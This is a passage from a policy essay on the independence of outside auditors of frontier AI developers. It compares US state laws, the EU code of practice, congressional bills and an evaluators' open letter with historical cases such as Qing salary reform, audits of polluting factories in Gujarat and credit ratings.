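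The Act therefore has several provisions that the accord lacks. It requires an audit every year, so each audit has to finish before the next is due. The framework is public, so outsiders can read what the developer promised and see whether the auditor checked it. The publication rules also make it harder for a developer to share an unwelcome report only with its board. But developers still write their own frameworks, and a vague one could lead to a vague audit.

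Under California's AB 1405, the state will set up a register of AI auditors, and only those on it may offer or conduct AI audits. The companion law, SB 813, asks a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations, the laws' term for outside AI auditors. Most of the companies that signed the accord are based in California, so the register could eventually cover many of the auditors they hire.

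With a register, the state at least knows who is doing the work and can strike off anyone who does it dishonestly. How much protection it offers will depend on what applicants have to show. If they need only a name, an address and a fee, a captured auditor can register as easily as an honest one. The working groups will presumably include developers, who know the technology best and would have to follow the standards, but who also have the most to gain from lenient ones.

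An older Californian law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and explain how they use outside assessors, but it does not require them to hire any. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing this law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. That seems plausible, since a developer would rather maintain one framework than a different one for each state.

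Virginia has done the least so far. HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state might license third-party auditors and to recommend a law. If all goes as planned, legislators will consider a licensing bill in early 2027. Licensing is usually stricter than registration because the state must find applicants fit for the work before they can start.

All three states also face a shortage of standards. According to the Transparency Coalition, the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk is the one released in 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal body. It is voluntary and under revision, and lawmakers are using it as a baseline. But it was written for organisations that build or use AI. Besides knowing what a careful developer does, an auditor needs to know how much evidence is enough and which clients to refuse.

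### The European code

The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on companies that offer general-purpose models, with extra duties for models that carry "systemic risk", chiefly the largest ones. A company can show that it meets these duties by signing and following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

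That chapter commits signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their riskiest models, in addition to their own testing. The developer picks the evaluators. The code's listed qualifications cover expertise, information security and the protection of commercial secrets. These matter, but a contractor that the developer favours could meet them all.

A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as a similar one already assessed, or if it searches early and still cannot find a qualified evaluator. The code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days. Both exceptions are reasonable in principle, since repeating an identical test wastes money and qualified evaluators are scarce. But the second could also reward a developer for offering unattractive terms. If it proposes two weeks of limited access and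 a strict confidentiality agreement, and every qualified evaluator declines, it arguably qualifies for the exception.

Reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A European evaluator's work therefore reaches an outside body that can question the developer. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act, but not merely for leaving a voluntary code. A developer that abandons the code must still find another way to show that it complies with the Act.

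### Bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a comparable law. In early December 2026, Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to stop a dangerous model, and would leave stricter state laws in force. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

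The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would change the auditor's position most, because it would place government evaluators inside the companies. The developer would not choose or pay them and could not threaten to hire someone else, which would remove most of the financial pressure. But the evaluators would still share an office with the engineers and depend on them for explanations. They would also answer to the government, and an administration that wants American companies to win the AI race might not welcome a report that delays a release. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, so even if it passed quickly, it would not help with the audits due this winter.

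### What the evaluators ask for

The most detailed terms on independence come from people who evaluate AI. On 18 September 2026, eleven days before the White House signing, more than 100 people published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Others run or work for organisations that evaluate AI, such as Transluce, METR and SecureBio, and would gain work if developers accepted its terms. The heads of several developers had just called for outside evaluators to work inside their companies, an arrangement known as embedding, and the letter sets five conditions for it.

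- **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. Developers may not own or govern them, give them other significant business, or pay them according to what they find.
- **Several evaluators.** Each developer brings in more than one organisation, with expertise in different risks, and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
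- **Openness.** Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak to the board without a filter and can publish, after a redaction process with a time limit and a short list of permitted grounds.
- **Protection from retaliation.** A developer may not sue or starve an evaluator for reaching an unflattering conclusion, and the evaluator needs funding that will survive one.
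- **Access.** Evaluators get what the company's own senior risk assessors get, including systems, data, offices and private conversations with staff, except for sensitive data about customers and other outsiders.

The conditions deal well with three of the four routes to capture by limiting financial influence, securing access to information and protecting against retaliation. They do much less about the fourth, personal ties. The general duty to disclose conflicts would presumably cover an evaluator married to one of the developer's engineers, but the letter sets no waiting period before an evaluator can take a job at the company. The access condition also makes friendships with the company's staff more likely. The signatories call their list incomplete, and its weak coverage of personal ties is the largest gap.

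Some terms would also need a numerical threshold before anyone could enforce them. The ban on "other significant commercial business" would stop an accountancy firm from auditing a developer's models while earning tens of millions from that developer for consulting, but it might not stop a firm with one small training contract. Whether a large consultancy such as Accenture could audit a developer might depend entirely on the threshold chosen.

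The letter's test and Anthropic's test can also produce different results for the same evaluator. Suppose a small non-profit gets 60% of its income from assessing one developer, for a fixed fee, and does no other work for that developer. It meets the letter's specific bans on ownership, side business and payment by result, though it may not meet the condition on lasting funding. By Anthropic's test, it is financially dependent and should not do the work. Suppose instead that a global firm gets 1% of its income from the developer, most of it for installing software. It is hardly dependent, but the software work is the kind of side business the letter bans. A strict standard would apply both tests, and would disqualify quite a few of the organisations that now do this work.

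The signatories want conditions like these in formal, enforceable standards. As a model, they point to AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. A few organizations already use it, and the letter links to a Transluce evaluation on mental health, a May 2026 METR report on frontier risks, and SecureBio's statement of principles. All three organizations are evaluators, and an evaluator gives up little by adopting a standard that strengthens its own position. It would mean more for a developer to accept the standard as a condition of every contract, because the developer would be giving up control.

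*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, adds four assurance levels that measure how much an audit could have caught. The other rules mostly distinguish only between having an audit and not having one, and a developer could satisfy the accord with an audit at the lowest of the four levels.

The levels measure how thorough an audit is, not how independent the auditor is, and a more thorough audit may even make independence harder to keep. A third-level audit takes several years, which is long enough for auditors to become insiders at the developer. It also relies on at least one auditor being honest and competent, so the open letter's call for more than one evaluator helps. The principle that an auditor's duty to the public comes first is only a proposal, so it has no legal force, and an auditor who acted on it might breach their contract.

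| Rule | Who must undergo an audit | Who picks the auditor | Terms on independence | Who receives the report | If a company breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, with December deadlines | The six signatories | The developer | "Independent", undefined | A committee of the developer's board | Bad publicity |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of frontier models, every year | The developer arranges the audit | An independent third party | The public, under the Act's publication rules | It breaks state law |
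| California AB 1405 and SB 813 | Nobody; they regulate auditors | Clients, from the state register | Working groups will set standards | Depends on the standards | Unregistered auditors may not work |
| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody yet | Undecided | A commission will recommend licensing terms | Undecided | No duty yet |
| EU code of practice | Signatories with systemic-risk models | The developer | "Independent external evaluators" with listed qualifications | The EU's AI Office | No fine under the code; fines under the AI Act |
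| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Frontier developers | The government | Government evaluators | The government | Not law |
| Open letter | All frontier developers, if they agree | The developer, which should pick several | No ownership, significant side business or payment by result | The board and the public | No penalty |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Frontier developers, if they agree | Usually the developer | Duty to the public comes first | Those who rely on the audit | No penalty |

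### Whether loose rules are a good start

Desai considers the missing definition the accord's main loophole. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour, she writes, and customers and regulators would not know how much to trust either assessment. She wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they begin, work to defined criteria, explain their methods and undergo independent quality review. Her reading of the accord is correct. Her firm sells assurance, but requiring disclosure would not particularly favour it.

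The main argument for loose rules is that more companies will sign them. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the accord "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Six rivals that disagree about how dangerous their products are signed it, and a strict definition of independence might have driven some of them away. But Meta is one of the companies facing an audit, so Zuckerberg can be expected to favor lenient terms. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign even with these terms.

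A better argument for a pledge over a statute is that nobody yet knows how to audit AI well. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want them to, that people disagree about which risks matter most, and that a model's eventual uses are hard to predict. Krywko reports that AI systems are also changing faster than the methods for testing them. If a law had fixed a list of tests two years ago, auditors might now be spending their time on tests that every model passes. The accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly and update their standards, which is easier with a pledge than with a statute.

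This is a strong argument for leaving test methods open, but it has little bearing on independence. Deciding whether an auditor may own shares in the client doesn't require a better theory of neural networks. Accountants wrote rules on auditors' shareholdings and side business even though they barely understood the products of the companies they audited, and the evaluators' open letter states its main bans in a single sentence.

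The shortage of auditors is a more serious obstacle to strict rules. Few people can judge a frontier model, and many of them have worked for a developer, taken its money or trained its staff. If the accord had barred everyone with such a tie, some companies might have found nobody to hire by 31 December. Cost would also be a problem for smaller developers. Desai herself warns that assurance too expensive for small firms would leave gaps in the market.

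But a rule can be useful without disqualifying any auditors. The companies could have agreed that every auditor would publish its ties to the developer, its fee, the scope of its work and any limits on what it may report. This would have taken little money or effort, and readers could have decided for themselves which ties worried them. The companies can still do this without a new law or another White House meeting, by writing those terms into the contracts they sign this month.

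## Who chooses the auditor and who pays

Publishing an auditor's fee lets readers see who paid it, but the auditor still has a reason to please whoever awards the next contract. A bigger change is to have someone other than the inspected company pay or choose the auditor. The Chinese state tried something similar with its magistrates in the 1720s, and economists tested the idea on pollution auditors in India almost three centuries later.

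### The Yongzheng emperor's salary reform

County magistrates, like their fee-taking runners, could not live on what the state paid them. *The Magistrate's Tael* (Zelin, 1984) puts a magistrate's official salary at 45 taels of silver a year (a tael was a little over an ounce). A private secretary who understood law or accounts cost him around 100 taels, and he needed at least two. The state paid runners about six taels each and paid nothing to the clerks who kept the files.

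Magistrates made up the difference by adding surcharges to the land tax. Zhuang Chengzu, a magistrate in Sichuan, collected an illegal 10% surcharge. When investigators questioned him, he said he had spent it on runners' wages, repairs to the city wall and the prison, a charity school, a bridge and much else. By his account, he had spent slightly more than he collected. Zelin doubts that Zhuang was especially upright, but a magistrate who collected nothing extra could not have paid for repairs to the prison.

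The Yongzheng emperor, who came to the throne in 1723, legalised one surcharge and fixed its rate, usually between 10% and 20% of the tax. In most provinces, magistrates came to send this money to the provincial treasury, which used part of it for public works and part for large salary supplements, known as "nourishing virtue" silver. Henan province set aside 215,200 taels a year for the supplements. By 1728 even an assistant county magistrate there, whose salary was 40 taels, received another 80. An official's income therefore no longer depended on how much he could extract from local taxpayers.

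The results in northern China were impressive. Henan went from chronic deficits to a surplus that reached 600,000 taels, and its governor spent some of it on granaries, city walls and famine relief. Zelin concludes that the reform removed much of officials' need for corruption. But the emperor was also investigating old deficits and punishing the officials responsible, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the supplements rather than from fear of punishment.

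The reform did much less about clerks and runners. Shaanxi's accounts for 1726 do include clerks' wages, and the reformers tried to bring lower staff under the same discipline as officials. But clerks still kept the tax registers, and even a well-paid magistrate could not easily tell when a clerk had altered a receipt.

Officials in the rich province of Jiangsu examined about 10.1 million taels of unpaid tax from 1712 to 1726. They blamed theft by magistrates' staff for 4.3 million taels and theft by the officials themselves for only about 30,000. These figures are shaky because at least two-thirds of the recorded thefts rest on confessions, and some runners took bribes to accept the blame for other people's debts. The arrears also date from before the reform reached Jiangsu, so they don't show that the supplements failed. But they do suggest that most of the stolen money was taken by staff,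 whom the supplements barely reached. A fund for AI audits could leave a similar gap if it paid the lead auditor well but left specialist subcontractors to find their own funding.

The reform faded because the supplements did not keep up with costs and the government kept taking money back. In 1740 the next emperor, Qianlong, ordered the provinces to draw up fixed spending schedules for the Board of Revenue, the finance ministry in Beijing, to approve. Officials rarely revised these schedules, although prices almost tripled over the century. The Board also moved surpluses from well-run provinces to poorer ones. Around 1809 the court told the governor of Anhui to withhold half of his officials' supplements until the province had cleared its old deficits, many of which their predecessors had run up. By 1820 the court admitted in an edict that deductions were taking some officials' entire supplement.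 Officials went back to illegal surcharges, and low salaries and fee-taking were still a problem in the dynasty's last years, as Hickey discusses in *Fee-Taking, Salary Reform, and the Structure of State Power*.

Magistrates now depended on a treasury that needed money itself, instead of on local taxpayers. Anyone who sets up a common fund to pay AI auditors would need to let fees rise with costs, and to stop whoever holds the fund from spending it on other things when money is short.

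### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors themselves comes from a two-year experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential for pollution have had to submit an audit every year. Under the ordinary system, the factory chooses an audit firm and pays it. The auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the wastewater and the chimney, and send their report to the factory and the regulator. The rules looked strict because the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, limited how many factories each team could take on, and could strike off a firm that filed false reports.

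Regulators, auditors and factory owners all told the researchers that the information in the audit reports was unreliable, and the regulator hardly looked at it. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but taking all the samples and having a laboratory analyse them would have cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. At that price, some auditors were evidently selling reports without doing the measurements.

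The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers left 240 plants, chosen at random, under the ordinary system. For the other 233 they changed four things:

- They drew an auditor at random for each plant, and the plant had to accept it.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool. The fee was a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
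- They sent staff from engineering colleges to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat visits are called back-checks.
- In the second year they tied pay to accuracy, as measured by the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

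Late in the second year, the same colleges also checked a sample of plants under the ordinary system, whose auditors did not expect it. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with actual pollution in both groups.

The ordinary audits were as unreliable as their reputation suggested. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust from the chimney), but back-checks put the figure at 59%. Most of the reported readings were just under the limit, where a false reading would attract less attention than a very low one. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, probably because making up a reading just under the limit was cheaper than measuring.

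| Measure | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings that auditors reported as just under the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |

The new system therefore cut false passes by about 80%, but auditors under the new rules still reported far more particulate readings just under the limit than the back-checks found.

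Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, 15 of them in the second year. These firms were less likely to report that a reading met the standard when they worked under the new rules than when a factory had hired them. This is the most useful finding for AI auditing because it means that the same firm reported more truthfully under different terms, and that the experiment did not simply attract more honest firms.

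The reform also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups, and the average was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group (a standard deviation measures how much readings vary from plant to plant). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants appear to have cut back most, while the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is consistent with how the regulator used its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, which it kept for plants far above the limit.

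The size of this effect is uncertain. A few ordinary plants with extremely high readings account for part of it, and capping them reduces the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues argue that the readings were genuine, because the same plants had poor records and tested badly for other pollutants. Even the lower figure would be a real improvement, but that improvement depended on a regulator with the power to punish. A better audit of an AI developer might change much less if only the developer's own board could act on it, as under the White House accord.

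### Why nobody can say which part worked

Every plant in the reformed group received the whole package, so the experiment shows the package's combined effect but not the effect of each part. The reformed plants would have looked the same whether the back-checks or the random draw had produced the entire effect.

To measure the effect of each change separately, the researchers would have needed to assign plants to different combinations of changes, such as a random auditor without back-checks, or back-checks with an auditor the plant chose. Four changes, each either present or absent, make 16 combinations. With 473 plants, each combination would have had about 30, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

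Combining them also made sense. A well-paid auditor who faces no risk of a back-check can take a bribe on top of the fee. Back-checks are weaker if factories still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency continues to bring in business. A randomly assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover laboratory tests will probably skip them. Each part may do little alone, in which case the improvement can't be divided among them.

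The paper does have some weaker evidence on the separate parts of the reform. Reported pollution jumped at the reformed plants at the start of the second year, exactly when the accuracy bonuses began, but not at the ordinary plants. This suggests that the bonuses helped, although something else could have changed at the same time. The bonuses can't explain everything, because the two groups' reports had differed since the first season, before anyone had mentioned a bonus. There are also tentative signs that auditors reported more accurately at ordinary plants after a surprise back-check there.

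Extra money alone probably doesn't explain the difference. A firm that worked in both groups had the same finances whichever factory it was visiting, yet it reported differently. Duflo and colleagues also cite Di Tella and Schargrodsky's study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, which found that higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. If this holds more widely, developers will gain little by only paying their auditors more.

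Random assignment would also be harder to arrange for AI audits. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, they all measured the same pollutants by the same methods, and a second team could repeat the test at the same pipe. Few organisations can examine a frontier model, and they specialise. If a random draw sent a biology group to inspect a company's computer security, the report would be independent but of little value. An outside body could instead draw from a short list for each kind of risk. The same evaluator might be drawn again, but the developer would no longer make the choice.

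### Credit ratings

Credit ratings are a second case in which the subject of a report pays for it. A company that borrows by selling bonds, called the issuer, usually pays an agency to grade how likely it is to repay. Investors rely on the grade, but the issuer is the agency's customer.

Duflo and colleagues summarise two 2011 studies of these ratings. In one, Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that the same companies received from two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Different methods might lead two agencies to disagree, but they wouldn't obviously lead them to disagree more when the client is more valuable.

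Griffin and Tang studied one credit rating agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans that banks sell to investors in slices. One team, which was closer to the business side, rated new products, and another team monitored them afterwards. The monitoring team's judgements were more accurate, and the size of the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Investors who bought the products had therefore relied on the less accurate team, although the agency had people who could judge the products better.

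Neither study is an experiment, and neither shows that an analyst deliberately changed a grade for money. They are still useful alongside Gujarat, where auditors could invent a number. Ratings depend on judgement, as will much of an AI audit, and a favourable judgement is harder to expose than a false reading.

In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, tried to fix this with an agreement under which issuers had to pay rating agencies upfront. An agency that already has its fee can't lose it by giving a low rating. The AI Evaluator Forum letter's ban on payment by result has the same purpose. But the issuer can still take its next bond to a more generous agency.

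Payment by investors has a different weakness. Few people have a reason to subscribe to ratings unless the ratings are withheld from the public. Businesses that buy AI services would face the same problem if they tried to fund audits together. Any hospital, for example, would benefit from a careful audit whether or not it helped pay for it.

### When silence is cheaper than honesty

The power to dismiss an auditor can matter more than the fee. In an invented example, an auditor finds a serious fault in a developer's safeguards. If it reports the fault, it has a 50% chance of losing the client, which is worth $2 million in future profit. Its expected loss is 50% of $2 million, or $1 million. If it gives the developer a false clean report, it has a 5% chance of being found out and facing a $10 million penalty, which is an expected loss of $0.5 million. The false report would therefore cost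 the auditor $0.5 million less on average.

In general, honesty is the cheaper choice when

*q* × *V* < *p* × *F*,

where *q* is the chance that an honest report loses the client, *V* is the client's future value, *p* is the chance of detection and *F* is the penalty. The fee for the present audit doesn't appear, because the auditor receives it either way. Doubling that fee would change nothing unless it also made the next contract more valuable, and in that case it would make silence more tempting.

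| Situation | Expected loss from an honest report | Expected loss from a false clean report | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $1 million | $0.5 million | False report |
| Chance of detection rises to 15% | $1 million | $1.5 million | Honest report |
| Client cannot dismiss the auditor | $0 | $0.5 million | Honest report |
| Detection at 15%, but three other clients may also leave | $1.6 million | $1.5 million | False report |

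With the first set of numbers, the two choices cost the same when the chance of detection is 10%, so raising it to 15% makes honesty cheaper. Taking away the client's power to dismiss the auditor also makes honesty cheaper, even if the chance of detection stays at 5%. In the last row, the auditor has three other clients, each also worth $2 million, and each has a 10% chance of leaving after hearing about the adverse report. That adds $0.6 million to the cost of honesty, which makes it the more expensive choice again. This is a realistic worry in AI because there are few developers, and they are likely to hear how an auditor treated a rival.

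The auditor also has to be able to pay the penalty. A non-profit with $3 million in the bank cannot lose $10 million, so a 5% chance of a $10 million penalty has an expected cost of only about $150,000. The chance of detection would have to be about one in three before honesty became the cheaper choice, unless the auditor also feared losing its licence or reputation.

Real auditors are usually less calculating than this. Many would report the fault whatever the consequences for themselves, and some would soften the report without working out what they stood to gain. But if honest auditors lose money while dishonest ones keep their clients, dishonest auditors will tend to do more of the work over time.

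An auditor whom nobody could dismiss could do careless work or demand favours in return for a good report, much as a runner could. Somebody must be able to remove a bad auditor, but it should not be the company that has just received a bad report.

### Who funds AI evaluators now

Commercial testers openly sell their services, but it is harder to tell how much an evaluator funded by both donors and developers depends on a particular company. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluations almost always take place under privately negotiated, confidential contracts, so an outsider often can't find out whether the developer paid a fee or how much of the evaluator's income it represented.

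The market for AI safety audits is growing as developers bring evaluators inside. The Business Index's *AI Safety Auditing Is Becoming Big Business* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic as the customers and describes the cheques as "coming straight from the very labs being graded". This is a business newsletter's summary rather than a disclosure from either company, and it does not show that every evaluator inside a developer takes a fee.

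Refusing a developer's fees helps an evaluator stay independent, because it has no fee to lose. But the evaluator can still depend on the developer for computing power it would otherwise have to buy. Testing a large model takes a lot of computing, and Brundage and colleagues report that outside assessors generally have a fraction of developers' computing budgets. A developer can fill the gap by giving the evaluator free credits to run the developer's models.

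Suppose a non-profit has a cash budget of $2 million a year, takes no money from developers and uses $400,000 worth of free credits from one of them. It can truthfully say that it accepts no payment, but if the developer withdrew the credits, it would have to raise 20% more money or run fewer tests. The credits that create this dependence may also cost the developer little to provide.

Credits that an evaluator can use only to test the model under audit are much like access to a company's books, which no one expects an accountant to pay for, but credits that it can spend on its own research are a gift. Even credits restricted to the audit can do harm if the developer may reduce them partway through. An evaluator could deal with most of these problems by agreeing on the amount with the developer before testing begins and publishing it with the report.

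An evaluator's donors can also have a financial stake in a developer. A foundation might give an evaluator $3 million a year and hold $400 million of shares in a developer. If a critical report lowered the share price by 1%, the foundation would lose $4 million, more than its annual grant. The foundation may never mention the shares, and its staff may want tough audits, but the evaluator's director is likely to know where the money came from. Selling the shares would remove the conflict. If the foundation won't sell, the evaluator could at least refuse to audit that developer.

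Donors who own no shares in AI companies can still prefer some findings to others. Someone who gives money because they fear an AI catastrophe may be more impressed by an alarming report than by a reassuring one. An evaluator that depends on such donors therefore has a reason to exaggerate, and developers would be entitled to point this out. It is useful for an evaluator to state that it takes no money from AI companies, but that statement doesn't cover credits, donors' investments or the findings donors hope for.

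### Other ways to pay

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to payment by the developer, including payment by insurers, from funds run by regulators, or through a levy on the industry. They recommend none of these, because there is little evidence on how well any of them works, but they think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention.

Having the developer pay has two practical advantages: the money is available now, and the cost falls on the company whose product creates the risk. But, as in the invented example, whoever pays usually also chooses the auditor, and can choose a different one next year. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. Such terms would help if they prevented a developer from ending the contract early, but the developer could still hire someone else once the contract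 expired.

Under an industry levy, each developer would pay into a common fund that pays the auditors. This comes closest to the central pool in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy could support many more audits. If each of the accord's six signatories had two audits a year at $1 million each, about the price of a moderately thorough audit, they would cost $12 million a year in total, or $2 million per company. Cost is not the main obstacle for companies of this size.

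Control of the fund is a bigger problem. If the industry's own association ran it, developers would still choose their auditors as a group, and they might agree to avoid the strictest ones. With only six contributors, a single large company could also threaten to leave and withdraw a large part of the budget. The Gujarat experiment did not test whether factories would keep paying into a fund that produced worse reports about them, because the researchers raised the money themselves. A legal duty to pay would make the fund much safer.

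**Insurers.** An insurer that covers a developer's losses has a reason to want an accurate report of how likely those losses are, because it loses money if the auditor is too lenient and may lose the customer if the auditor is too harsh. This makes the argument for insurers stronger than the argument for any other private payer.

But an insurer cares about the losses it has agreed to cover. If a policy pays out at most $500 million, an accident that does $50 billion of damage costs the insurer no more than one that does $500 million. The insurer therefore has little financial reason to pay for tests that distinguish between the two, although the difference matters greatly to everyone else. Insurers have also been asking governments to let them exclude AI risks from some policies, and an insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to audit it. Two of Brundage's co-authors work for the AI Underwriting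 Company, which presumably has a commercial interest in insurers taking on this role. But the argument that insurers have an incentive to audit doesn't depend on their word, and it is sound for losses up to the policy limit.

Philanthropic donations are useful for developing new tests and starting organisations that no customer would yet pay for. But they are unpredictable, which makes them a poor basis for audits that must happen every year, and a developer that disliked an evaluator's findings might only have to wait for the grant to end. A large endowment would solve both problems, but would give the evaluator less reason to listen to anyone, including people who complained that its work was poor.

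**The state.** Public funding would remove a developer's financial hold on its auditor, as would the draft SAFE AI Act, though the developer might still lobby the politicians who set the auditor's budget. Governments want their own country's companies to win, and may also want a model for their armed forces. A government could also push an auditor towards harsh findings about a company that had annoyed a minister.

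Public inspectors can also be captured. The High Court in Gujarat introduced private audits because the state's own inspections seemed to be failing. In Qing China, the Board of Revenue examined the provinces' accounts for the central government but was short of money for its own clerks and paper, so it collected a supposedly voluntary fee from the officials whose accounts it was checking. Zelin writes that no official could expect approval without paying, and that the Board could overlook a great deal if he did. A public auditor with too small a budget may end up depending on the people it inspects, just as a private one does.

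None of these payers is free of conflicts, but the payer doesn't have to choose the auditor. A developer could pay while an outside body picked the auditor from a list of qualified firms, fixed the fee and decided whether to renew the contract. The developer would then lose its main threat against the auditor, which is not renewing the contract. The outside body's members would have to be people who did not work for developers or auditors, and the developer could veto an auditor only over a specific conflict or security concern. Because the body would not need to raise money for the audits, it could be quicker to set up than a levy or a public fund.

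The six signatories could begin this month without waiting for such a body. Each could sign a three-year contract with its auditor instead of a one-year contract, place the full fee with a third party at the start, and give up the right to end the contract because of the findings. The auditor would still have to think about renewal in the third year, but it could publish unfavorable findings in the first two without losing its funding.

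## Job moves, shareholdings and long relationships

A three-year contract protects an auditor's income, but it also gives the auditor and the developer's staff three years to become friends. Some of them may be friends already, from an earlier job or from university. Chinese governments worried about such ties for about two thousand years, and they usually responded by moving officials around.

### The rule of avoidance

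The rule of avoidance dates from the Han dynasty. It was meant to keep officials away from relatives and friends, and to stop them from building a local following that could defy the throne. Under the Qing, an official appointed by the central government could not serve in his native province, or in any part of another province within 500 *li* (between 250 and 300 kilometres) of his home. Close relatives, by blood or marriage, could not serve in the same chain of command, and the junior of the two normally had to move.

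Fixed terms limited the ties an official formed after he arrived. According to SamuraiWiki (2015), a volunteer-written encyclopedia, a magistrate's term was usually three years, and most magistrates did not speak the local dialect.

Modern China provides good evidence that hometown ties affect audits. Its provincial chief auditors oversee inspections of city governments' accounts, sometimes including those of their own hometown. *Hometown Ties and the Quality of Government Monitoring* (Chu, Fisman and colleagues, 2021) compared audits of the same city under different chief auditors. The audits found 38% less questionable money when the chief auditor came from the city. Permanent differences in honesty between cities cannot explain this, because the comparison is within each city. A city might conceivably behave better under an auditor who knows its tricks, but leniency seems more likely.

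The main drawback of the avoidance rule was that it left each new magistrate dependent on clerks and runners whom the rule did not cover. *Bureaucracy from the Bottom Up* (2025), a study of the diviners who worked in Qing local government, finds the same pattern among minor officials, who together outnumbered the magistrates, often served for longer, and knew the dialect and the local balance of power. The ties that the rule was supposed to cut therefore survived among the magistrates' subordinates. An AI audit firm would repeat this mistake if every few years it replaced the partner who signs the report but kept the same engineers or subcontractor.

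Changing who pays and appoints auditors can also weaken a local tie, without moving anyone. In 2016, six Chinese provinces took control of the budgets and staffing of city audits from the cities. *Audit Centralization and Audit Quality* reports that detection of suspicious spending rose by more than 50% compared with provinces outside the pilot. It also rose in cities whose auditors had been in post since before the change, and who knew the same people but no longer depended on the city for their budgets and careers. The audit firms in Gujarat likewise reported more truthfully when the factory was not their customer. Both results suggest dealing with pay and appointment first, then rotating people if friendships are still a problem.

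### The rules for accountants

Accountants can work in their home towns, but some face limits on how long they can audit the same client. In the United States, the partner who leads the audit of a listed company and the partner who reviews it must both leave after five consecutive years and stay away for another five. According to *Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality* (2014), the law Congress passed in 2002, after Enron's collapse, cut the term from seven years to five and raised the absence from two years to five. The SEC, the American securities regulator, lets some other partners on the team stay for seven years. The audit firm itself can stay for as long as the client wants it.

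The European Union makes companies change the audit firm as well, normally after ten years at most. Countries may extend this limit to 20 years if the company puts the work out to tender, or to 24 if two firms audit it jointly, according to CEAOB, the committee of Europe's audit regulators. The old firm must then stay away for four years, according to the regulation's text on Better Regulation. Accountancy Europe's *Audit Rotation 2022* (2022) reports that individual partners must leave after seven years at most and can return after three.

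### Whether new auditors find more

Factory inspections may be a better guide to AI audits than audits of company accounts are, because factory inspectors visit the site and depend on what the staff tell them. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 inspections of 5,819 factories in 66 countries by one large firm between 2004 and 2009. The inspectors looked for violations of labour and safety rules, such as child labour and blocked fire exits. The firm assigned them mostly by language and availability, so there is little reason to think the worst factories got the strictest inspectors.

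Teams reported 4% fewer violations, an average of 6.2 instead of 6.5, when one of their members had inspected the factory before. This comparison accounts for factories fixing problems between visits, but it cannot show whether the returning inspectors had made friends, grown bored or stopped noticing problems.

In the same data, inspectors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agents paid for the inspection than when the buyer did, about twice the 4% difference for familiarity. Experience mattered more than either. The researchers estimate that a team whose longest-serving member had five years at the inspection firm would report roughly a fifth more violations than a team whose longest-serving member had one. A veteran returning to a familiar factory should therefore still find more than a novice who has never seen it. Rotation is worth having if the replacement is about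 as good, which a firm of several hundred inspectors can easily arrange but a non-profit with four people who understand model weights would find hard.

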